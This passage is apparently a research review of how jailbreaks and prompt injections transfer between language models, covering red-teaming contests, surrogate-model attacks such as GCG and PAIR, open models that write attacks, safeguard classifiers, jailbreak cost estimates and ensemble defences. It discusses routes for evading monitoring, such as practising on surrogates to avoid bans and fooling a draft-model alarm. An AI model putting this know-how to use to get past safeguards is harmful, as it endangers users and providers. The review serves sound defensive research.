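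Imperfect reruns make the results harder to interpret, but they don't exaggerate the asymmetry. Some of the 44 attacks probably worked on Opus by luck the first time, and these should transfer less well than strong attacks. A set of attacks that all worked reliably on Opus might therefore have transferred even better to other models.

### The same pattern in the 2025 contest

An earlier Gray Swan contest, the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, had produced similar evidence. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in March and April 2025, more than 60,000 of which succeeded. Participants could give the agent harmful instructions directly or hide them in material the agent would read. Hidden instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct instructions.

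The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each pairing of model and scenario, and tested the attacks that had worked on each model against the others. Attacks that had worked on robust models again also worked on weaker ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 were among the best sources of transferable attacks, and o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were among the easiest targets. Andy Zou, who worked on both contests, said in a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer across models.

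The result for o3 needs some caution because the organisers added the model late in the contest, when participants already had attacks that had worked on other models. The organisers suspected that this inflated the success rate on o3, and it could also have made attacks from o3 look unusually transferable.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* interprets the pattern differently from the 2026 study, suggesting transferability as a measure of an attack's strength, which is close to the single-scale account. But it also found that attacks transferred especially well between related models, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and generally worked best on the model they came from. If a single scale explained transfer, an attack from a strong model should work even better on a weaker one. The pattern therefore seems to depend partly on strength and partly on features of particular models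 and families.

A larger model isn't necessarily more robust. According to the same study, GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. The most capable model also isn't necessarily the best source. In the 2026 contest, the correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and the attack success rate was -0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models.

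### Attacks written by people and attacks found by search

People wrote the attacks in both contests, so the asymmetry may not apply equally to computer-optimised strings. A robust source is useful only if the attacker's method can succeed on it. A person who fails against a robust model can try a new idea, but GCG often finds nothing useful on such a model, as Meade and colleagues saw with Llama 2, and what it does find may fit only that model.

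Readable attacks have often transferred better than optimised strings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared prompts written by PAIR's attacker model with GCG suffixes, using Vicuna as the source model for both. The PAIR prompts transferred better to every target except GPT-3.5. PAIR prompts that worked on GPT-4, a stronger source, also transferred well to Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The proposed explanation is that readable prompts work through their meaning, and models trained on similar text respond to that meaning in similar ways.

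The results in *SoK* are less clear-cut. The paper took attacks prepared on four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and tried them on three open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results. Its last column is the success rate on the target divided by the rate on the source, averaged over pairs of models.

| Method | How it works | Success on targets | Target rate ÷ source rate |
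|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Searches for tokens that produce a compliant opening | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAP | Uses persuasion | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| PAIR | Has an attacker model rewrite the prompt | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| Flip | Applies a fixed text transformation | 22.9% | 1.32 |
| Best-of-N | Makes many random alterations | 4.1% | 0.42 |
| CipherChat | Encodes the request | 3.7% | 0.14 |

*SoK* concludes that strategies devised by people transfer best, but the highest transfer rate it reports is for an optimised attack, LLM-Adaptive. That attack lost more than half its effectiveness when it was moved to a new model, whereas PAP lost little. An optimised attack can therefore transfer often simply because it starts out very strong.

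A ratio above 1 means that an attack worked more often on the target than on the source. *SoK* attributes such ratios to sources that were safer than the targets, as in the contests. The averages exaggerate this effect, though. Another method, DrAttack, has a ratio of 2.62 although it succeeded on only 11.4% of requests to the targets. The ratio is large because DrAttack had worked on just 2.5% of requests to Claude in the direct tests, and dividing by a small number gives a large result.

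Optimised attacks can also transfer to very weak models. Cai and colleagues give the example of an automated jailbreak for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that also got an unsafe reply from OPT-125M, which is 560 times smaller. But OPT-125M had no safety training to overcome, so this is weak evidence about what the models share. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Climbing the Hill* that attacker models trained on strong targets can also succeed against models they have never practised on.

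### Where to look for attacks

An attacker is unlikely to find an attack that works on a robust model by practising on a less robust one, even a large one. Tests by Hofer and colleagues on Qwen and GPT-5 suggested that crude attacks already work on the less robust model, so the attacker has little reason to look for better ones.

Robust models are better for finding attacks that transfer, but the search is slow. Only about one attempt in 200 succeeded on Opus 4.5 in the 2026 contest. Practising on Opus would waste effort for an attacker who cares only about an easier target, but it makes sense for one who wants a single attack to work on many models or who can't practise on the target.

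Developers of weaker models are therefore exposed to attacks that people find on stronger ones. A benchmark built from attacks on weak models will make a strong model look safer than it is, because the benchmark contains few of the attacks that could work. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks in the contest's set came from Opus 4.5.

Large differences in robustness persist among newer models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes the model as the company's most robust yet on the same kind of test. If the asymmetry still holds, attacks on these Claude models would be the most valuable to find, but neither source reports how well they transfer.

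## Whether open-weight surrogates help attackers against closed frontier systems

An open model helps an attacker only if the attacker couldn't have done as well without it. A fair test would compare how often two attackers succeed when they have the same money, time, skill and tolerance for risk, but only one has an open model. A transfer rate doesn't measure this difference because it leaves out how often the attacker would have succeeded without the open model.

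Few experiments compare attacks with and without an open-weight surrogate. In the closest one, Sitawarin and colleagues nearly doubled their success rate on Llama-2-7B by using Vicuna to guide the attack. But Llama-2-7B is a small open chatbot closely related to Vicuna, so the gain on a closed frontier system could be much smaller.

### Three routes to forbidden help

Someone who wants help that a closed model refuses to give can search for a jailbreak directly on that model, develop one on an open surrogate and try it on the closed model, or misuse the open model instead.

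| Route | Computing | Queries to the closed system | Risk of an account ban | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on the closed system | Little | Tens to many thousands | Highest | Low for weakly defended systems, high for others |
| Prepare the attack on an open surrogate | Minutes per request on one chip, for a small surrogate | A few if attacks transfer well, many if not | Lower | Enough to run a published attack program |
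| Misuse the open model | Enough to run the model | None | None | Low once its refusals are gone |

A surrogate mainly helps attackers avoid detection by reducing the number of harmful queries they send to the closed system. If each harmful query carries a 1% risk that the company closes the account, an attacker who makes 90 queries, the most that PAIR allows per request, has a 40% chance of keeping the account. The chance is 95% for an attacker who practises on a surrogate and sends five finished prompts.

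This saving depends on the transfer rate. If each finished prompt works with an independent probability $t$, the attacker needs $1/t$ of them on average, which is five at a transfer rate of 20% and 100 at 1%. At 1%, the attacker would do no worse by running PAIR directly on the target. But if a direct search of a well-defended target takes thousands of queries, even a 1% transfer rate would save most of them. A low transfer rate therefore doesn't show that surrogates are useless against the best-defended systems. However, failures tend to fall on the same requests, so the real number of attempts could be much higher than $1/t$.

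Direct searches for jailbreaks have become harder on some systems. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The testers could still break every system they tried. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

### What a suffix from a small model costs

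A small surrogate also saves computing. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much by counting the arithmetic operations that an attack uses. A model with $N$ parameters needs about

$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations to process $L$ tokens, and computing gradients takes about twice as many again. The researchers added up the operations used by the target, the judge and any attacker model, then recorded the average total per request at which an attack first reached a 50% success rate. The table gives these totals in trillions of operations (TFLOPs) for three Qwen2.5 models, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. The template attack wraps the request in one of eight well-known disguises, chosen at random at each step.

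| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

GCG took 20 times as much compute on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the smallest one, while the template attack took less than three times as much. An attacker using GCG therefore has a reason to run it on a small surrogate, provided the suffixes transfer.

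Ehghaghi and colleagues made adversarial suffixes on a surrogate model and tried them on Qwen3-8B. The success rate rose quickly over the first few steps, then levelled off at 15%. They conclude that suffix quality and the target's robustness set this limit, and that more compute would not have raised it.

The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. Their searches ran for at most ten steps, compared with 500 in the original GCG experiments. In their general procedure, a search also stops as soon as the attack succeeds. If they followed it here, nearly all the searches on the small surrogate would have stopped within ten steps, before the suffixes could improve further. A longer search over several surrogates might have done better.

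It is also unclear which surrogate they used. The setup description lists Tulu3-8B-DPO, a model built on Llama 3.1, but the results list Qwen2.5-0.5B. The test was therefore either between models of equal size from different families or between models from one developer with a 16-fold size gap. The "closed" target, Qwen3-8B, was an open model standing in for a closed one, without any of the filters a company might add. The 15% also includes any requests that Qwen3-8B would have answered without an attack.

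Even if the 15% figure is right, the surrogate may have added little. In the researchers' direct attacks on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model related to the target, templates succeeded on 86% of requests and PAIR on 98%. Neither attack needs the target's weights. An attacker limited to ten queries would probably have done far better by sending templates to the target than by transferring suffixes to it.

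The saving in compute is also small in practice. Running GCG on all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, or about one to three minutes per request. An attacker with enough compute to do that on a small surrogate usually has enough for a larger one. The operation counts are more useful for comparing attacks than for judging whether an attacker could run one.

### Open models that write the attacks

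An open model can also help attackers by writing jailbreaks, as the attacker model in PAIR does. It only has to be good at persuasion and at learning from the target's replies, so the two models don't need to share a flaw.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. The 22 attackers were open models fine-tuned to remove their refusals. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker used up to four methods, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 harmful requests. An attack on a request counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and the researchers kept the best method's result for each pair.

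They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were usually harder to break. For a fixed target, success followed an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. If $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and target's exam scores, the curve is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate}) = k\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)\big]+b, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

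The median values across the targets, excluding a few that fitted badly, were $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$. With these values, an attacker that scores 62%, about the same as the best one in the study, would succeed on 5% of requests against a target that scores 85%. An attacker that scores 75% would succeed on 13%, and one that matches the target would succeed on 31%. A company's existing system therefore becomes easier to attack each time someone releases a better open model, so Panfilov and colleagues advise companies to retest their deployed systems after such a release.

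This kind of help can grow even if no suffix ever transfers, and open models are only a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that combines several benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. A new closed model is therefore ahead of every open model that could be used to attack it when it comes out, but it will probably lose that lead if it stays on sale for more than a few months.

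The attacker could instead use a closed model to write the jailbreaks, but its developer can see the requests, and the model may refuse, as some safety-trained attacker models did in tests by Hofer and colleagues. An open model with its refusals removed avoids both problems. It can also act as its own judge. When Panfilov and colleagues replaced the judge inside the attack with a better one, the success rate over 25 attempts hardly changed.

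A better judge raised the success rate of the prompt judged most promising. An attacker with a poor judge has to send more prompts to the target, which raises the risk of a ban. Every attacker in this study used the target's replies to improve its prompts, so the open model helped the attacker write better prompts but did not hide the search for one that worked.

The curve doesn't fit every model. Four early Llama models, three from the Llama 2 generation and one from Llama 3, were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. Later Llama models fit the general trend. An exam score is also a rough measure of attacking skill. Success correlated better with the attacker's scores in subjects such as psychology than with its scores in science and engineering, which suggests that persuasion matters, though more capable models score higher on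 nearly everything. The strongest reason to doubt the curve's predictions is that a company can improve the defences around its model without changing the model's exam score.

### Safeguard classifiers and the price of a jailbreak

A closed service may have one safeguard classifier that checks the user's message and another that checks the reply. For an attack to work,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{message passes})\times P(\text{model complies}\mid\text{message passes})\times P(\text{reply passes}\mid\text{model complies}).$$

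If these probabilities are 40%, 30% and 20%, the attack succeeds 2.4% of the time. An attacker who practises on an open model without classifiers learns only about the middle probability. The search may lower the other two, for example by producing gibberish that the first classifier easily recognises. A reply check is a particular obstacle to transfer, because even a jailbreak that works perfectly on the model produces harmful text that the classifier can catch.

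A safeguard classifier is a weaker barrier if attackers can obtain it or something like it, as Kolter's team could with Llama Guard in 2023. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks developed without access to a layered defence still partly transferred to it, and advises companies to keep their safeguard models and closely related models private.

The best recent comparison of complete closed systems is FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. They made 1,000 random combinations of these techniques, and an experienced tester designed another 500. In July 2026 they tried the combinations on the flagship models of four companies, using requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear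 and explosive weapons.

To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per subject and dropped those that failed on more than half. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, then tested those that passed again on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set for a subject. They then estimated the cost of finding one by random search.

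| System | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs are lower limits. Zero successes in 1,000 random tries is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, and there may be no such jailbreak to find. The costs also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking the systems than for predicting what a criminal would pay. In a human-labelled sample, the automatic judge missed about 24% of the real successes and wrongly flagged about 2% of the failures, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

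Timm and colleagues credit the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. The test covered each service as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the filters from that of the models' own training. Newer models were not always safer. Random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3, although Grok 4.5 did resist the biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3.

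A surrogate would have been almost pointless against Grok and Gemini, since an attacker could find a reliable jailbreak for less than $300 by combining public techniques. Timm and colleagues didn't tailor the combinations to any system, and some techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in every subject. Companies often block the exact wording of a widely shared jailbreak, but the researchers found it more useful to rebuild the idea behind it in new words, so ideas can carry over between systems after the original prompts have stopped working.

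Surrogates could matter more for Claude and GPT, where the public techniques failed, but the leaderboard doesn't test this. Timm and colleagues left out GCG and every other method that searches for an attack step by step, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They note that these methods can work best on systems that resist fixed prompts. The results also cover only the subjects that companies guard most carefully, so getting help with fraud or harassment could cost much less.

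### Misusing the open model instead

An attacker who has an open model may not need the closed one. Suppose a closed system's help is worth 100 to the attacker and an open model's help is worth 80. A transferred attack that works 15% of the time is worth 15 on average, far less than using the open model. The attack would have to work more than 80% of the time to be better. But if the open model can't do the task at all, any chance of success with the closed one is a gain.

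The small gap in capability therefore weakens the case for transfer while making open models better at writing attacks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open models of mid-2026 performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Davies's figures also came from UK AISI.

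Open models were also cheap to use, and their refusals were easy to overcome. A long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek did not get as far. DeepSeek occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

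Some tasks still need the newest closed models. The British and American testing institutes found that Kimi K3, then about to be released as an open model, performed well below the latest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). An average gap of three or four months between open and closed models can hide a much larger one on the most dangerous tasks, where an attacker would have the most reason to break into a closed system.

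Misusing an open model also doesn't help an attacker who wants to use prompt injection to hijack someone else's agent, because the owner has already chosen the model. Transfer matters more in this case, since the attacker may get only one chance to plant the text. But anyone can buy access to the same closed model and practise on a copy of the agent. Injections optimised on a small Qwen3 model rarely worked on GPT-5, so practising on the target model looks like the better plan for now.

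### The argument over releasing weights

Critics of open releases argue that surrogates help attackers, who can practise on a downloaded model indefinitely without being monitored or risking a ban. The Combating Terrorism Center at the West Point military academy points out that nobody can recall an open model, whereas a company can update, restrict or withdraw a closed one. The evidence on attack-writing models strengthens the critics' argument, since each better release could make other companies' deployed systems easier to attack.

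Transfer is a weaker argument against any particular release, because attackers already have the small models they use for GCG, and those will remain available whatever companies do next. A new open model adds to the danger only if it resembles current closed systems more closely than existing open models do, or writes better attacks. Even if the new model were kept private, attackers could still use the closed models themselves, which were the best sources of transferable prompt injections in the 2026 contest.

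Supporters reply that open models let defenders find flaws first. FAR.AI's own test relied on an open DeepSeek model, with its refusals removed, to write many of the harmful requests, and on other open models to rate them, because closed models often refused. UK AISI likewise says some of its safety research requires access to weights. This benefit goes mostly to outside researchers, because a company can run GCG on its own closed model without a surrogate.

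Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if the company learns of it and fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Until researchers have such a way, defenders lose some of their advantage. Fixing a closed system also doesn't protect copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

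A third position is that transfer distracts from the larger danger, which is an open model's own abilities. For jailbreaks, the evidence favours this view. Suffixes from small surrogates have done poorly on recent closed systems, while anyone can remove an open model's refusals and use it directly. A company deciding whether to release weights should therefore worry first about what the model could help people do, then about how well it writes attacks on other systems, and much less about its use for making suffixes.

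The security of the weakest closed system also matters. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its results, argues that an attacker turned away by one company will try the next. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 was vulnerable to a $58 attack, so attackers could have got much the same help from it as from an open model of similar ability. Withholding such an open model would have protected the public less than it seems.

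## Whether varied training and varied models stop transferred attacks

If attacks transfer because models share flaws, a defender could try to give each model different flaws. Researchers have tested this mostly on image classifiers, either by training a network on attacks made against other networks or by training several networks to fail in different ways. Both methods stop many transferred attacks, but they work less well against stronger attacks or an attacker who copies the defence.

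### How a network learns to hide its gradients

In adversarial training, an attack alters some of the training pictures and the network learns to label them correctly. Multi-step attacks make the best training examples but take a lot of computation to generate, so early work on ImageNet used one-step attacks such as the fast gradient sign method.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network can do well in training against a one-step attack without becoming robust. The training can instead curve the network's loss near each picture so that the gradient is misleading. The attack follows the gradient, so it produces weak alterations, and the network easily labels the altered pictures correctly. Researchers call this gradient masking.

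For example, let the loss at distance $u$ along some direction be

$$L(u) = 1 - 0.1u + u^3.$$

The slope of the loss at the original picture is $-0.1$, so a one-step attack moves to $u=-1$, where the loss falls to 0.1. Moving to $u=+1$ would have raised it to 1.9. The network looks safe against its own attack, but an attack computed on another network whose gradient points towards $+1$ would succeed.

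Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in an Inception v3 network trained on its own one-step attacks. Those attacks made it misread 26.6% of pictures, against 69.6% for an ordinary Inception v3. Attacks made on an ordinary Inception v4 made the trained network misread 36.3%. When the attacker used the trained network's own gradient but first took a small random step away from the picture, the error rate rose to 64.8%.

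### Borrowing attacks from other networks

Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its attacks from other networks that are already trained and stay fixed. For each batch of pictures, the attack comes either from the network being trained or from one of these fixed networks. The network being trained can't weaken a fixed network's attacks by changing the shape of its own loss, so it has to learn to label the altered pictures correctly. These attacks are also useful training examples because many of them transfer.

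The table gives error rates on ImageNet. The last column shows the error rate under the most successful of 20 attacks made on networks that the researchers kept out of training.

| Network and training | Unaltered pictures | Own one-step attack | Best transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, own attacks only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
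| Inception v3, two fixed networks added | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks added | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, own attacks only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed networks added | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For the last network, the best transferred attack raised the error rate by only 6.8 percentage points. Adding a third fixed network hardly helped Inception v3, so Tramèr and colleagues credit most of the gain to separating the attacks from the network being trained. Greater variety among the attacks seems to matter less.

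An attacker with the weights could still defeat these networks, so the method protects mainly against transferred attacks. Multi-step attacks, and one-step attacks that began with a random step, worked about as well as they had on the Inception v3 trained only on its own attacks.

### Better attacks undo much of the gain

Tramèr and colleagues found that multi-step attacks transferred poorly and that using several surrogates at once didn't help. Two years later, Dong, Pang and colleagues fooled the same three defended networks by combining multi-step attacks and multiple surrogates with a new technique (*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, 2019).

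They noticed that defended networks rely on different parts of a picture than ordinary networks do. An alteration tuned to the parts that matter to an ordinary surrogate can therefore miss. Their attack looks for a single alteration that works on many copies of the picture, each shifted by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, but image networks respond almost identically to slightly shifted pictures, so the attacker can blur one gradient instead:

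$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(W * \nabla_x L(x)),$$

where $W$ is a grid of weights and $*$ means averaging each value with its neighbours according to those weights. The table shows how often attacks made on four ordinary networks fooled the defended ones.

| Attack | Inception v3, two fixed | Inception v3, three fixed | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
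| One-step, blurred | 39.1% | 38.8% | 31.6% |
| Multi-step with random resizing | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Multi-step with random resizing, blurred | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

The last attack succeeded 82% of the time on average against eight defences, although none of the surrogates had any defence. So the earlier low rates were partly due to the weak transfer attacks of 2017. Dong and colleagues chose the amount of blurring by checking what worked on several of the defended models, so an attacker without that feedback might do slightly worse. Their 1,000 test pictures came from a competition, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those of Tramèr and colleagues.

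### Ensembles trained to disagree

Another defence runs several networks on the same picture and averages their answers, so an attack has to fool several at once. Using different architectures is not enough. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) reports that an ordinary ensemble of four network designs labelled 89.7% of small colour photographs correctly, but only 10.6% after a transferred multi-step attack. An ensemble with a single design did about as well after the attack, at 10.2%. The attacker had trained a separate ensemble with the same architectures on the same data.

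Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore trained the networks to have different gradients. If $g_a$ is network $a$'s gradient, training adds a penalty for alignment,

$$\log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(g_a,g_b)\big),$$

which is largest when the networks' gradients point the same way. Accuracy under the same attack rose to 42.4% for the mixed ensemble and 50.0% for the single-design one. It fell to 7.1% and 11.7% when the attacker made changes three times as large.

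Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, retested this method on an ensemble of three networks and found that more than 80% of attacks still transferred between two of them. Their own method targets the features that attacks exploit. For example, it might slightly alter a photo of a ship until one network's internal activations resemble those for a frog, then train the other networks to keep classifying it as a ship. The networks take turns, so each learns to ignore patterns that mislead the others. In an ensemble of three trained this way, only 3% to 6% of attacks that fooled one network also fooled another.

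Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and trained their own copy of it as a surrogate. The table gives accuracy for ensembles of eight networks. In the two transfer columns, an image counts as correct only if the ensemble labelled all 30 altered versions correctly.

| Training | Unaltered | Transfer from ordinary ensembles | Transfer from copies of the defence | White-box attack |
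|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient diversity | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | not reported | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | not reported | 40.8% |

DVERGE's accuracy fell by half when the attacker copied the defence. Keeping an ensemble secret therefore protects it much less if the attacker knows the training method. Adversarial training alone did better than DVERGE against both ordinary transfer attacks and white-box attacks, though it lost far more accuracy on unaltered images. With stronger alterations, DVERGE's accuracy against ordinary transfer attacks fell to 11.2%, compared with 63.9% for adversarial training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DVERGE spreads flaws among the networks without removing them. *LOTOS* (2024) notes that newer ensemble methods often add adversarial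 training.

Training three networks took 1 hour normally, 7.5 hours with gradient diversity, 10.5 with DVERGE and 11.5 with adversarial training. An ensemble also has to run every network on every input. For a large language model, that would multiply the computation needed for each reply.

### Why different gradients are not enough

An attacker who knows two networks can harm both with a single step, even if their gradients are perpendicular. If $S$ is the cosine between the gradients, the direction halfway between them has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+S)/2}$ with each. For perpendicular gradients this is 0.71, so a step in that direction does 71% of the usual damage to each network. With $N$ perpendicular gradients the figure is $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 35% for eight networks, and the attacker can make up for the loss with a step nearly three times as long.

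Curvature is a second problem, because gradients that are perpendicular at the original picture may line up a short distance away. *TRS* (2021) takes both problems into account in a limit on how often targeted attacks transfer. It calls a model $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. For two such models,

$$P(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_1+\xi_2}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\beta\epsilon^2},$$

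as long as the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the models' average losses on ordinary inputs, $\epsilon$ is the length of the attack, $B$ is the largest gradient length, and $S$ is now the largest cosine on any input. The remaining term, $\ell_{\min}$, is the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's chosen label on an unaltered input. In words, transfer must be rare if both models are accurate, their gradients are short and point in different directions, and those gradients change slowly.

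Suppose $\xi_1+\xi_2=0.2$, $\ell_{\min}=5$, $\epsilon=1$ and $B=2$. If the models are perfectly smooth ($\beta=0$), the limit is 20% for fully aligned gradients and 13% for perpendicular ones. Raising $\beta$ to 1 increases the limit for perpendicular gradients to 34%. At $\beta=1.5$ their limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts the transfer rate.

The limit helps more with designing a defence than with certifying one, because $S$, $B$ and $\beta$ are extremes over all possible inputs, which nobody can check for a large network. *TRS* applies it in training by penalising aligned gradients and large gradients at points near each training picture. On handwritten digits, an ensemble trained only for different gradients had 0.0% accuracy under a white-box multi-step attack. An ensemble trained with both penalties had 93.0%, compared with 69.2% for DVERGE. Smoothness contributed slightly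 more than gradient diversity, so much of the benefit came from making each network harder to attack.

### Small models as an alarm

Transfer can also help a defender. If a jailbreak made for a large language model also works on a small one, the small model can reveal the attack before the large model answers. In May 2026, Cai and colleagues tested a screen based on this idea:

1. A small "draft" model, such as the 125-million-parameter OPT, writes 20 replies to the user's message.
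2. LlamaGuard 2, a safeguard classifier, checks each draft together with the message.
3. If more than 15% of the drafts look unsafe, the system refuses. Otherwise it sends the message to the large model.

Harmless messages almost never produce unsafe drafts, so the screen can block a message when as few as four of its drafts are unsafe. It can therefore catch a jailbreak that works on the draft model only some of the time. If the drafts were independent, the screen would catch 98% of jailbreaks that produce an unsafe draft 40% of the time, but only 13% of those that do so 10% of the time.

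Compared with using LlamaGuard 2 on the message alone, drafts from OPT reduced the share of attacks that got through by 57% for GCG and 7.74% for AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts. GCG prompts also transferred to the small models more often than AutoDAN prompts did, perhaps because a GCG suffix leaves the harmful request in plain words and OPT has no safety training to stop it from answering.

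The usual alternative to the draft screen is to check the large model's finished reply. The draft screen let through 17.38% fewer attacks on average, but the advantage was far from consistent, with a standard deviation of 44.65%. It was also much faster, catching attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. The other check had to wait for the full reply and took over 334 seconds in the slowest case.

The reported false-alarm rate was 2%, the same as LlamaGuard 2's when given only the message. An appendix gives 5% at a looser threshold, which should have produced fewer false alarms, so the true rate is uncertain. Even 2% is a lot for a popular service. If one message in 1,000 is a jailbreak and the screen catches 90% of them, about 96% of the messages it blocks will be harmless. The harmless test messages were ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks, so the test gives little evidence of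 how often the screen would block legitimate questions on topics such as poisons or computer security.

A capable attacker could look for prompts that affect only the large model. Cai and colleagues write down a loss for this attack,

$$-\log p_{\text{large}}(\text{harmful reply}) + \lambda \log p_{\text{draft}}(\text{harmful reply}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding the alarm. They argue that different tokenizers would make the search difficult, but they did not run the attack. Their argument applies mainly to searches that use gradients. An attacker model like the one in PAIR could simply rewrite the prompt until the large model complied and the drafts looked safe. The draft models and LlamaGuard 2 are public, so the attacker could test the alarm privately. A cipher that only the large model understands might also get through.

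### A safeguard built on the same base model

Companies often build a safeguard classifier by fine-tuning a language model. If they start from the same base as the model it protects, both may fail on the same inputs. Let the main model fail on a share $p$ of attacks and the classifier on a share $q$. If their failures have correlation $\rho$, the share that beats both is

$$pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

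With $p$ and $q$ both at 10%, the chance that an attack beats both the main model and the classifier is 1% if their failures are unrelated, but 5.5% if the failures have a correlation of 0.5. A classifier's overall detection rate can therefore be misleading. A company needs to know how often the classifier misses attacks that have already beaten the main model.

A chatbot and a classifier built from the same base model may be vulnerable to some of the same attacks. In Tan and colleagues' tests, about half of the GCG attacks on a base model still worked on models fine-tuned from it, and Xiang and colleagues found that Llama models tended to fail on the same requests. But a classifier performs a different task, and it isn't obvious why a suffix that makes a chatbot start its reply with agreement would also make a classifier output "safe". Sharing a base may matter more if an attacker has the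 weights of both models and can search for one input that defeats them together, since a common tokenizer makes that search simpler.

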